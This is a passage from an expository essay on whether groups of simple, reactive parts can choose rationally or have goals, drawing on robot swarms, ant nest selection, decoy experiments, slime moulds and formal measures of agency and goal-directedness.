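Two one-bit robots with the right controller can always meet, but larger groups can't, which is the reverse of the result for the theoretical robots. The results differ partly because the one-bit robots only have to touch, whereas the theoretical robots must occupy the same point. Two oblivious robots that keep moving to the midpoint between them get arbitrarily close, so they would touch if they had bodies.

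### A swarm with one goal

The one-bit swarm has low-level rationality, though without a guarantee. Each robot has two actions, and its sensor usually selects the one that helps the swarm gather. Because the robots never stop moving, a robot removed from the cluster would start working its way back. The swarm is also somewhat flexible, since it gathers from many starting positions and with very different numbers of robots.

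But it can't take up another goal. To make the robots cluster objects, the researchers had to change the sensor and run a new search. The simulated shepherds can herd to different destinations, but they can't do other tasks. Oblivious robots, however, can form a series of patterns one after another under certain conditions, as Das, Flocchini and colleagues showed in *Forming Sequences of Geometric Patterns with Oblivious Mobile Robots*. The robots identify the next pattern from the one they are in. The swarm can therefore change its immediate aim without remembering anything, but only within the series the designer chose.

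The one-bit swarm also cannot recognise that it has succeeded. After the last robot joins the cluster, all the robots keep searching for others and use up their batteries. Gauci and colleagues suggest that a robot could sleep after turning on the spot for some time, and wake now and then to check. It would need a timer to do this, so it would no longer be purely reactive.

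## Ant colonies that choose more consistently than single ants

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* choose between nest sites, so biologists can test whether their choices are coherent. Nobody could test this in the robot swarms, which had one goal and no options to rank. The ants live in small cavities, such as a crack in a rock or a hollow acorn, and the whole colony moves out if something destroys its nest. Biologists can offer the same new nests to a colony and to a single worker, and compare how consistently each chooses.

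A single ant can remember the way to a nest, so she isn't a purely reactive part. Pratt, Sasaki and Shaffer (2010), in *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies*, stress how much ants in a group have in common with solitary animals. A lone worker can choose a nest entirely by herself. Ant colonies are therefore evidence about what fairly simple parts with some memory can do together, although the step that selects the nest may need hardly any memory.

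### How an ant colony moves house

About a quarter of the workers go out as scouts, according to Tyler, Sasaki and colleagues (2024). Each scout inspects the sites she finds and prefers those with dark interiors and small entrances, which are probably easier to defend.

*A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) describes what happens after a scout accepts a site. She goes home and leads one nest-mate back to it, with the follower walking close behind her, which is called a tandem run. The follower inspects the site and, if she also accepts it, can lead runs of her own. When the number of ants at the site reaches a quorum, they switch from leading nest-mates to carrying them, which is much faster. They also carry the queen and the brood.

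The colony combines its scouts' individual choices through the quorum. Support can build up at several sites at once, but the site that reaches the quorum first has a large advantage. No ant has to keep a tally for the whole colony, because a scout only needs to sense how crowded her own site is. The ants' positions serve as an external memory of how many scouts have accepted each site.

### A better nest wins without a comparison

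In an early experiment with a good and a poor nest, 79% of the active ants visited both, and 92% of the ants that switched between them recruited to the good one. Scouts can therefore look as though they remember both nests and pick the better one.

Robinson and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, in which each ant has her own fixed threshold of quality. She accepts a nest if it seems better than her threshold, and otherwise forgets it and goes on searching. In their model, the thresholds have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the ants' errors in judging quality also have a standard deviation of 1. Ants then accept a nest with a quality of 6 on 76% of visits, and a nest with a quality of 4 on 24%.

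Suppose 100 scouts search for these two nests, each search is equally likely to lead to either, and every ant accepts at the average rate. On average, the result is:

| Search | Accept the better nest | Accept the poorer nest | Still searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 of 50 visitors | 12 of 50 visitors | 50 |
| 2 | 19 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 9.5 of 12.5 | 3 of 12.5 | 12.5 |

If the quorum is 30, the better nest reaches it during the first search. On these averages the poorer nest would never reach it, because only 24 of the 100 scouts would accept it. Most of the ants that visit both nests reject the poorer one and then find the better one by chance, and no ant compares the two.

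Tandem runs widen the gap. If each ant that accepted a nest in the first search leads one nest-mate there, and the followers accept at the same rates, the numbers rise from 38 and 12 to about 67 and 15.

The result doesn't depend on the ants searching so evenly. Robinson and colleagues estimated that a real scout that leaves a nest finds the same nest again 70% of the time. With that figure, 71% of the scouts still end up at the better nest, down from 76%.

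In simulations of the early experiment, 98% of the switching ants chose the good nest, although they could not remember the nests they had visited. The 92% in the real experiment therefore does not prove that ants compare nests. The threshold rule also explains a test in which the poor nest was 30 cm from the old home and the good one 120 cm away. PCT's *How house hunting ants choose the best home* reports that 41% of the ants that found the near, poor nest first later switched to the far, good one, while only 3% switched the other way.

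To test the rule directly, Robinson and colleagues glued tiny radio tags to 752 ants from six colonies and offered each colony one dark nest and two bright ones. Twenty ants found the dark nest and then a bright one before the quorum was met. If these ants remembered and compared the nests, they should have gone back to the dark one. Eleven did, and nine went on to the other bright nest, which is about what chance would produce.

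Twenty ants are too few to establish whether ants compare nests. If each ant had a 70% chance of returning to the better nest, 11 or fewer of 20 would still do so about one time in nine. Robinson and colleagues also couldn't exclude a rule in which an ant adjusts her threshold after each nest she sees, because it predicts almost the same behaviour. Their result is stronger evidence that ants don't need to compare nests than that they never compare them.

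Under the fixed threshold rule, an ant is close to a purely reactive part because her response to a nest depends only on what she senses there and on a threshold that never changes. Much like the forgetful cart, she needs one bit of memory to stay committed after accepting a nest. Real ants need more memory to lead others to the site.

The ants' thresholds must also differ, unless errors of judgement have the same effect. If ten ants judge perfectly and all have a threshold of 5, every ant will accept a nest of quality 6 or 8, so the colony can't tell the two nests apart. If their thresholds run from 1 to 10 and each ant accepts any nest whose quality is at least her threshold, six ants accept the first nest and eight accept the second. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, argue that any group of units that can only respond "yes"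 or "no" can find the best option in this way, and that neurons are such units. In their experiment, colonies of another species, *Myrmica kotokui*, preferred the better of two options, and the workers' thresholds varied.

Honeybees reach a similar result by a different rule. In ants, a nest's quality affects whether a scout recruits others to it. Robinson and colleagues explain that a honeybee scout almost always advertises a possible nest she finds, but dances for longer if it is good.

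### What a decoy tests

A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of the others. Shops use decoys to sell things. A customer who can't decide between a cheap camera and a better, more expensive one may buy the expensive one after seeing a third that costs just as much but takes worse pictures.

*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* sets out two conditions that a decoy can break. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third becomes available:

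P(A) / P(B) without the decoy = P(A) / P(B) with it

Regularity is a weaker condition, which only requires that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. The table shows invented results for 100 choices between A and B, with a decoy that resembles B but is worse.

| | A | B | Decoy | Same odds? | Regular? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no decoy | 50 | 50 | | | |
| decoy takes equally from both | 45 | 45 | 10 | yes | yes |
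| decoy takes only from B | 50 | 40 | 10 | no | yes |
| decoy makes B more popular | 35 | 60 | 5 | no | no |

The last row shows the effect that shops hope for. It is incoherent because the decoy changes neither A nor B, so a chooser that gave each option a fixed value would have no reason to rank them differently. A chooser that preferred B with the decoy present and A without it could lose money by paying to swap back and forth, like the person with circular preferences among drinks.

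In these experiments, "irrational" means inconsistent in this way. It doesn't mean the ant chose a bad nest, since A and B may be equally good. A colony that always chose the worst nest on offer would count as rational.

### Decoys for ant colonies and for single ants

Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt tested whole ant colonies with decoys in 2009. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that they built two nests that forced a trade-off for the acorn ant *Temnothorax curvispinosus*. Nest A was dark inside but had a large entrance, while nest B had a small entrance but was bright. The 26 colonies split about equally between them.

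Edwards and Pratt then added decoys, such as a nest that resembled B but was even brighter. A decoy like this had no effect, although they had expected it to draw the colonies towards B, as similar decoys sway people, honeybees and hummingbirds.

This alone is modest evidence of consistency. If 26 ant colonies each choose once between equally attractive nests, the number that choose B will often be two or three away from 13 by chance, so a small decoy effect would be hard to detect. The decoys might also have been too weak to influence any ant.

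To address the second worry, Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave isolated ants and whole colonies the same difficult choice between two main nests. The isolated ants switched their preference depending on which unattractive decoy nest they had encountered. The colonies kept the same preference whether or not a decoy was present.

A majority vote wouldn't explain why ant colonies choose more consistently than single ants. Voting cancels random errors, but it magnifies an error that all the voters share. If a decoy made each of 101 ants 60% likely to choose B, a majority would choose B about 98% of the time. Sasaki and Pratt stress that the error they found in single ants was systematic, so the colonies must have avoided it in some other way.

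Pratt's explanation is that an ant in a colony typically knows only one of the nests, so she can't make the comparison that would mislead her. The threshold rule shows how this could work. Suppose nests A and B are equally acceptable and equally easy to find. If a decoy that few ants accept is added, a few scouts settle there, but the rest still divide equally between A and B, whichever of the two the decoy resembles.

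The rule isn't always perfectly consistent. With the nests of quality 6 and 4 and scouts that find the same nest again 70% of the time, the odds in favour of the better nest are about 2.4 to 1. Adding a third nest that ants accept on 10% of visits lowers the odds to about 2.1 to 1, assuming a scout that finds a different nest is equally likely to find either of the other two. The odds fall because scouts visit the same nest repeatedly, and a third nest changes how often they reach each of the others. An effect this small would be very hard to detect with 26 colonies.

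A lone ant that followed a fixed threshold rule would ignore the decoy too. The lone ants did not, so they must have used another method, most likely comparing the nests with each other. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, conclude that single ants can compare nests directly. They suggest that this may be useful when a colony has split between two sites and has to reunite. They also caution that workers rarely make decisions in isolation and did not evolve to live alone.

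The experiment compares an ant colony with ants removed from one, and isolation changes what an ant does. This weakens the claim that a rational whole emerged from irrational parts. Inside the colony, the same ant may inspect one nest, accept or reject it, and never do anything inconsistent. The social arrangement might therefore prevent inconsistent choices rather than correct them. The colony as a whole still contributes, because many ants are needed to cover all the nests when each ant sees so few.

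Dividing the work also helps when there are many options. *Ants are just as clever (and stupid) as people* (2014), a blog post by a long-time collaborator of Pratt's, describes an experiment by Sasaki in which ants chose among as many as eight nests, some good and some bad. Single ants did well with two nests, but with a large number they chose a bad one nearly half the time, while colonies seldom did.

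Ant colonies may also use their time more sensibly. If two nests are almost equally good, choosing the worse one does little harm, so the decision should be quick. People tend to do the opposite and take longer when the options are close. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* (2019) reports that lone *Temnothorax albipennis* workers also took longer when the nests were similar, whereas colonies decided faster.

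### Why ant colonies get easy choices wrong

Consistent choices are not always accurate. Sasaki, Granovskiy, Mann and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, offered ants a dark nest and a second nest whose brightness they varied. When the nests were nearly alike, colonies chose the darker, better one more often than single ants did. When the difference was large, single ants did better. Yong (2013), in *Madness of Crowds*, reports that single ants made about 90% of the easiest choices correctly, and colonies about 80%.

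To see why a quorum helps, suppose that ants commit to a nest one at a time, that each independently has a 76% chance of choosing the better nest, and that the colony chooses the first nest to reach the quorum.

| Quorum | Chance that the better nest wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 5 | 96% |

Real ants don't choose independently, because ants that have committed to a nest bring others to it. This positive feedback enlarges an early lead. In the extreme case, if the first ant to commit brought all the others, the colony would be right only 76% of the time, however large the quorum. Moderate feedback can turn either a slight difference in quality or an accidental lead into a clear majority.

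Sasaki told Yong that when many ants happen to find a bad nest quickly, they may reach a quorum there without knowing that a much better nest exists. A lone ant is less exposed to such accidents because she can visit both nests, and if one is dark and the other glaringly bright, she can easily see which is better. The ignorance that protects a colony from decoys can therefore also make it fail at easy choices. Sasaki and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a mathematical model with positive feedback, which supports the explanation but doesn't show that feedback caused each mistake.

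### Slime moulds and changing preferences

Making a decision through many local interactions doesn't guarantee consistency. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell without a brain, which spreads over its surroundings and moves towards food. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime-mould cognition, reports that the slime mould reliably picks the better of two options when they differ in one respect, such as food concentration or the amount of light.

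In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman gave a slime mould a harder choice, between food patches that differed in both quality and exposure to light, which slime moulds avoid. Its preferences formed a consistent ranking without cycles, as coherent choice requires. But when Latty and Beekman added a third, inferior patch, its preference between the original two changed. This change violates another requirement of coherent choice.

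Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, explain how this can happen in any group that uses positive feedback. In their model, the group's chance of choosing the best option depends on how strong the feedback is. If it is too weak, the group stays divided, and if it is too strong, the group settles on whichever option happens to gain an early lead. The best strength depends on the number of options. A group whose feedback suits two options may do worse with three, so its preferences can shift even though its members value each option as they did before.

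On this view, neither ant colonies nor slime moulds are rational or irrational by nature. Both use positive feedback, and either could be consistent in one test and inconsistent in another. The decoy experiments don't refute this, since they covered only a few combinations of nests. Nicolis and colleagues regard the feedback as a rule of thumb that is usually fast and accurate, and the inconsistencies as its drawback.

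Experience can also change an ant colony's preferences. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* describes a study in which Sasaki and Pratt let 54 colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus* choose between a nest with a small entrance and one with a dark interior. The colonies then spent time in surroundings where the available nests differed in only one of these features. When they faced the original choice again, more colonies chose the nest that was better on that feature. The number rose from 10 to 17 in one group of 26 and from 16 to 19 in the other group of 28, though the second increase is small enough that it could easily be chance.

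This is more plausibly learning, although by the strictest standard it looks inconsistent because the two nests hadn't changed. If all the nests in the area are equally dark, a scout gains nothing from checking the light and does better to attend to the entrance. Learning also complicates the decoy test, because an extra option is irrelevant only if it carries no information about the others. An ant that meets an unusually bright nest may have learned something about the other nests in the area. This could justify some of the lone ants' switching, but the colonies sent scouts into the same surroundings and did not switch.

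### Ants and people carrying the same load

Longhorn crazy ants (*Paratrechina longicornis*) face a different kind of problem from choosing among nest sites when they carry a large piece of food home through narrow gaps. CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness* recounts that Ofer Feinerman of the Weizmann Institute became interested in them when he saw ants carrying his colleagues' cat food across the floor. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* explains that this task suits a comparison of individuals with groups because the ants carry small loads alone and large ones together. Experimenters can therefore give the same puzzle to one ant or to many by changing its size.

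In an experiment published around the turn of 2025, Tabea Dreyer, Feinerman and colleagues had ants and people move a T-shaped load through two narrow doors. Aether Mug's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* describes the set-up. The ants pulled a 3D-printed T that smelled of food, and their nest lay beyond the second door. The people pulled a much larger T by its handles through a maze of the same proportions. The T fitted through the doors only if turned in a particular way, so pulling it straight towards the exit didn't work.

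| | Alone | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | 1 | about 7 | about 80 |
| People | 1 | 6 to 9 | 26 |

Single people easily beat single ants. Large groups of ants did better than single ants, whereas people gained little from working together. In some trials, the experimenters told groups of people not to speak or gesture, and hid their faces with masks and sunglasses. These groups did worse than single people, and large groups of ants sometimes outperformed them.

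Dreyer and colleagues attributed the ants' improvement to a kind of collective memory. A large group kept the load moving in the same direction for longer, which helped it avoid repeating its mistakes. This is in one respect a stronger case of emergence than nest choice, because a single ant can choose a nest without help, whereas here the group gained an ability that single ants largely lacked. But the result concerns success at one task, and doesn't show whether the group's choices are consistent.

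The comparison is also less fair to people than the headlines suggest. Ants often have to drag food through tight passages without talking, whereas people moving a sofa normally discuss which way to turn it.

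## When a collection counts as having a goal

People watching eighty ants turn a T-shaped load through two doors would say that the group was trying to get the food home, even if some ants were pulling the wrong way at that moment. In Dennett's view, which he calls the intentional stance, a system has goals and beliefs to the extent that treating it as if it had them helps predict its behaviour. The group can therefore have a goal without a hidden planner.

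The intentional stance is one of three that Dennett distinguished, as Abel, Barreto and colleagues explain in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). Someone who takes the physical stance predicts the toy beetle's path from its weight, its friction and the force of its spring. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the toy works as its maker intended and will therefore turn at an edge. Someone who takes the intentional stance supposes that the toy wants to stay on the table and expects it to do whatever keeps it there. For the beetle, the intentional stance adds nothing to the design stance and can mislead. If a child slowly tilted the table, a creature that wanted to stay on would cling or climb, but the toy would slide off. For eighty ants, it is more useful to talk of a shared goal, because predicting what they will do from each ant's separate reactions would be unmanageable.

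"Useful" is a vague standard, however, and researchers have looked for tests with a definite result.

### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. They contrast a firm with a rock that is the right size to block a pipe. The firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so its fit is an accident.

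Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. Either change makes left the better choice. A mouse that discovers this over repeated trials and switches to the left passes the test.

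The experimenter can also distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If the mouse is equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up, it should stop adapting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. If its choice no longer affects its position, it should stop adapting to the location of the cheese as well. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into a procedure for identifying the decisions and goals in a system, assuming that any agents respond optimally to each change.

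The toy beetle fails this test. Suppose someone altered the table so that the toy would fall if it turned at the edge, but would land safely on a second, slightly lower table if it drove straight on. The toy would still turn, because its front would still drop.

The toy does count as an agent if we include its inventor in the system, because Krupp would presumably have designed a car that kept going if he had known about the new table. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room is not an agent by itself, but is one together with its designer. They also hold that a program trained by reward is generally not an agent once its training has ended, although the training process is. By the same reasoning, the one-bit swarm is an agent together with the search that selected its robots' speeds, because the search would have selected different speeds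 if the robots' wheels had worked differently. In Kelemen's story, the mover and the turner meet by accident and there is no inventor, so an identical machine with that history would not be an agent even if we included its whole past.

The procedure can also find that a collection has a goal that none of its members has. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design for learning programs, in which a critic estimates how much reward each possible action will bring and an actor picks an action that the critic rates highly. In a detailed model, the critic and the actor are separate agents. The critic's goal is an accurate estimate and the actor's is a high rating, so neither has reward itself as its goal. A coarser model, which leaves out some of the variables, contains a single agent that acts to obtain reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

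The procedure sometimes merges separate agents. If a person and a robot have the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues consider an error.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They compare two hypotheses about a system, that it acts at random and that it pursues a certain goal with some degree of skill. For a single decision, the second hypothesis gives each act a probability proportional to

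e^(β × value of the act)

where β represents skill. If β is 0, all acts are equally likely, and as β grows, the best act becomes almost certain. One uses whichever β fits the observed behaviour best. The score is then the average of

log₂(probability of the act under the goal ÷ probability of the act by chance)

A score of 1 bit for an act means that the goal makes it twice as probable as chance does.

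Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β also gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so the score is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which turn 0.28 and 1 into 0.19 and 0.69.)

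A simplified calculation for the toy beetle on the four-by-four grid treats each step as a separate choice between advancing and turning, with the goal of not falling off the edge during that step. Away from the edge, both acts are safe, so the goal predicts each with probability 1/2, which is no better than chance. When the beetle faces the edge, only turning is safe, and it always turns, which scores 1 bit. The table compares the beetle with other machines from the same grid.

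| Machine | Steps out of sixteen when only one act is safe | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| beetle on its lap round the rim | 4 | 4 bits |
| machine that alternates between advancing and turning, starting at (2,2) facing east | 2 | 2 bits |
| turner at (2,2) | 0 | 0 bits |
| machine that tosses a coin | varies | 0 bits |

The score of 2 bits overstates how goal-directed the alternating machine is. The machine survives only because of where it starts; from there, it happens to turn at the two moments when it faces the edge. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations a system meets, and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might expose such accidents.

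The score also depends on the size of the table. On a grid with n squares along each side, a lap takes 4n steps and includes four forced turns, so the beetle averages 1/n bits per step. With the same rule, it averages 0.25 bits on the small grid but only 0.01 when n is 100. Staying on a large table is easy, so success there is weaker evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect when they scored the best possible behaviour for goals of different sizes in a simulated world with a cliff. The score fell from 37.8 for a goal one square long to 16.8 for three squares, but rose slightly to 18.9 for four.

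The measure also doesn't distinguish success from consistent failure. If a machine could turn at an edge but always drove off, it would score 1 bit for that step, the same as the beetle scores for turning. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such behaviour a negative score.

If we include the inventor, we score the choice of rule rather than each move. A machine with one yes-or-no edge sensor and two acts can have 2² = 4 fixed rules. Two of these are safe from every starting position. One is to turn at an edge and otherwise advance, and the other is to turn all the time. An inventor who wanted a safe toy would choose each of these with probability 1/2, whereas chance would give each 1/4, so the choice scores 1 bit. If the toy also has to travel, only the first rule, the beetle's, works, and the choice scores 2 bits. Once the rule is in place, the toy has only one possible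 act at each step, so its own moves score 0 bits.

### Numbers that sort themselves

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) report signs of problem-solving in a very simple collection, a row of numbers that sort themselves. Morphogenesis is how a living body takes shape, and the row represents organs that must end up in the right order from head to tail. Zhang and colleagues use "goal" to mean only a target state that a system has some ability to reach despite obstacles.

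An ordinary sorting program controls the whole list. In their version each number, which they call a cell, moves itself by one of three rules:

| Rule | What a cell can see | When it moves |
|---|---|---|
| bubble | one neighbour on either side | swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller, or its right neighbour if it is larger |
| insertion | all the cells to its left | swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller and the cells to its left are in order |
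| selection | the cell in its target position, which is initially the far left | swaps with that cell if it is smaller |

A bubble cell is purely reactive. A selection cell is not quite, because it keeps a target position that can change.

Each swap by bubble cells corrects the order of exactly one pair of numbers in the row and leaves every other pair as it was. As long as any two numbers are in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours, at least one pair of neighbours is too, so some cell can still move. The row therefore always ends up in order, whichever cells act first. Because each swap corrects exactly one pair, the cells need exactly as many swaps as the ordinary bubble program would for the same list. With rows of 100 numbers, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of swaps between the cell and ordinary versions of either bubble or insertion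 sorting.

Zhang and colleagues then damaged some of the cells. A damaged, or "frozen," cell doesn't start a move itself. Other cells can still swap with a movable frozen cell, but an immovable one stays where it is. They report that the self-sorting rows coped with errors better than the traditional programs did.

The same damage can be harmless under one rule and prevent sorting under another. For example, the row 2, 3, 1 might have a 1 that is frozen but movable. Under the bubble rule, the 3 swaps to the right and then the 2 does, which gives 1, 2, 3. Either member of a wrong pair can start the swap, so a healthy cell can make the swap its frozen neighbour can't. Under the insertion rule, cells only move themselves to the left, and the 1 that needs to move is frozen, so nothing happens. An immovable cell can prevent sorting under the bubble rule too, because no cell can get past it by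 swapping with neighbours.

The most striking claim concerns what Zhang and colleagues call delayed gratification, which means moving away from a goal for a while in order to do better later. Nobody wrote this ability into the rules. They measure progress by sortedness, the percentage of cells that are larger than the cell on their left, with the first cell always included. If sortedness falls and then rises, the score for delayed gratification is

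(rise − fall) / fall

They report that rows temporarily gave up progress to get round a defect.

However, the score can be positive when there is no defect. A healthy row of bubble cells that starts as 2, 4, 1, 3 has only one possible first swap, and it lowers the row's sortedness:

| Row | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 75% | 1 |
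| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50, so the score is (50 − 25)/25 = 1. Yet the number of wrong pairs falls at every step. The row appears to lose progress only because sortedness compares neighbours alone. A dip in sortedness is therefore not enough to show a detour, and the argument must depend on differences between damaged and healthy rows.

Zhang and colleagues also mixed cells with different rules in one row and found that cells with the same rule tended to cluster, even though no rule refers to another cell's rule. If the experimenters assign the rules at random, these clusters can't remain once the row is sorted, because the numbers alone determine the final order.

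In the forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim reports that the podcaster Brett Hall objects to the whole approach. Hall argues that once each element acts by local rules, one is no longer studying the original algorithm. This is a fair objection to the idea that familiar programs had hidden abilities all along, but the bubble row is still an example of purely reactive parts that reach a target together.

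The row reaches its target from any starting order, so it has a goal in Zhang and colleagues' minimal sense. But it fails Kenton and colleagues' test, because if a fault made every swap exchange the wrong pair of numbers, the cells would keep following the same rules and scramble the row.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues argue that no test can determine whether a system is an agent until the observer has made some choices, which together they call a reference frame. They start from a definition of agency with four conditions, which comes largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. Each condition leaves something for the observer to decide, as cases from earlier sections illustrate.

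| An agent must | A choice the observer has to make |
|---|---|
| have a boundary | Does the shared string belong to a colony of grammars or to its environment? |
| be the source of its own actions | Does the explanation of the toy beetle's turn include its inventor? |
| have a goal | Does a broken thermostat that always gives 20° have the goal of 20°? |
| adapt its acts to its inputs | Does a purely reactive part adapt when its percept changes, or only apply a fixed rule? |

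The last condition matters most for reactive parts. A thermostat adapts whenever it switches the heating on if any change of output counts as adapting, but it never adapts if only a change in its rule counts.

The condition about goals is too easy to meet unless we restrict what counts as a goal. For example, we could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Abel and colleagues also point out that a goal that values every outcome equally is consistent with any behaviour.

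Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, and they offer a philosophical argument rather than a formal proof. But even if agency depends on a frame, the answer within a frame can be definite. Speed depends on a frame too, yet if two people measure a car's speed relative to the road and get different figures, at least one of them is wrong. Likewise, given the choices behind the grid calculation, the beetle scores 4 bits and the coin-tossing machine 0, no matter who does the calculation. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but one principle they mention is predictive or explanatory power, which would bring the question back to Dennett's standard.

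Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their counterexamples to MacDermott and colleagues' measure are unconvincing: a mouse in a grid without cheese, a stone in place of the mouse, and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. In each case the goal favours no act over another, so the score is zero. This seems right for a measure of evidence, because even a hungry mouse can't reveal its hunger if its choices make no difference. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't prove that the goal is absent.

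Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse's behaviour may not show whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. The beetle's lap fits both the goal of staying on the table and the goal of moving clockwise round the rim. The second predicts all sixteen steps and scores 16 bits instead of 4, although it is little more than a description of the beetle's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues concede that any system with fixed reactions gets the highest possible score if its goal can refer to its own acts. The score is therefore meaningful only once somebody has decided which outcomes a goal may refer to.

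Goal-directedness is also harder to measure in a collection. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, what each should do depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such interactions soon make the measurement computationally intractable. Purely reactive parts don't bluff or reason about one another, which removes some of the difficulty, but having many of them can still be a problem. Forty robots with two possible acts each have 2⁴⁰ joint acts, or about a trillion, at every step.

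Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to identify each network's task from its weights. These programs did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals are undetectable, since another method might succeed, but it is consistent with Rajcic and Søgaard's view that very different mechanisms can serve the same goal.

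They recommend simulating systems under varied conditions to see whether their behaviour persists. Somebody still has to decide which behaviour matters, but a simulation would at least distinguish the beetle from the alternating machine.

### Rational parts, irrational whole

The reverse of Kelemen's question is whether parts that each choose well can form a whole that chooses badly. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a rat that could have either of two goals: to reach a big cheese and a small blue one, or to reach the big cheese and a small pink one. If the small cheeses lie on opposite sides of the direct route, the average of the best paths for each goal can run straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. A rat with the combined goal would take a winding path and collect all three. Abel and Ho conclude that combining rational behaviours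 directly does not preserve rationality. Allen, the robot that added the repulsion from obstacles to its chosen heading, could get stuck in front of a wall for a related reason.

Voting can turn consistent preferences into a circle, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Suppose three subagents, the parts of a larger agent, rank three drinks:

| Subagent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
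|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tea | coffee | cocoa |
| 2 | coffee | cocoa | tea |
| 3 | cocoa | tea | coffee |

Each ranking is coherent. But two of the three prefer tea to coffee, two prefer coffee to cocoa, and two prefer cocoa to tea. A group that decided by majority would therefore have circular preferences.

The group can avoid this circle by swapping drinks only when no member objects, because every swap then has to suit everyone. Here somebody objects to every swap, so the group keeps whichever drink it has. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth argued that an outsider can't exploit such a committee through a circle of trades, even though the committee has no complete ranking of its options. What it ends up with can depend on what it started with. A group can therefore avoid contradictory choices without behaving like one person with a single scale of value.

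Wentworth and David Lorell came to a different view in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), arguing that the members of such a committee often have a reason to bargain in advance, because vetoes waste opportunities. Suppose a committee has two members and will receive one of two equally likely offers. One is worth 10 to the first member and −1 to the second, and the other is the reverse. With vetoes, the committee refuses either offer and nobody gains. If the members agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each gains (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 on average. A committee that always accepts offers with a positive total acts like one agent that maximises the sum of its members' values.

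Such a bargain requires members that can anticipate offers and keep a promise even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Purely reactive parts can't negotiate one, but a designer can build in the compromise for them. Allen's designers did this by setting in advance the strength of the robot's repulsion from obstacles relative to its chosen heading.

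## Whether flexible goal pursuit needs an internal model

Brooks designed robots that used the world in place of an internal model. Two decades earlier, Conant and Ashby (1970) had argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that whatever controls a system successfully must be a model of it. If they were right, even a thermostat would contain a model.

### The good regulator theorem

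Conant and Ashby consider a regulator and a system that together determine an outcome. They count the regulation as successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measure by its entropy. Suppose a room is cold on half of all days and warm on the others. A thermostat that heats the cold room and leaves the warm one alone produces a comfortable room every day, so the entropy is zero. (A heater that kept the room at 40° every day would also score zero, because the measure rewards constancy rather than comfort.)

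They prove that the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed act for each state of the system. In symbols, it is a mapping

h: S → R

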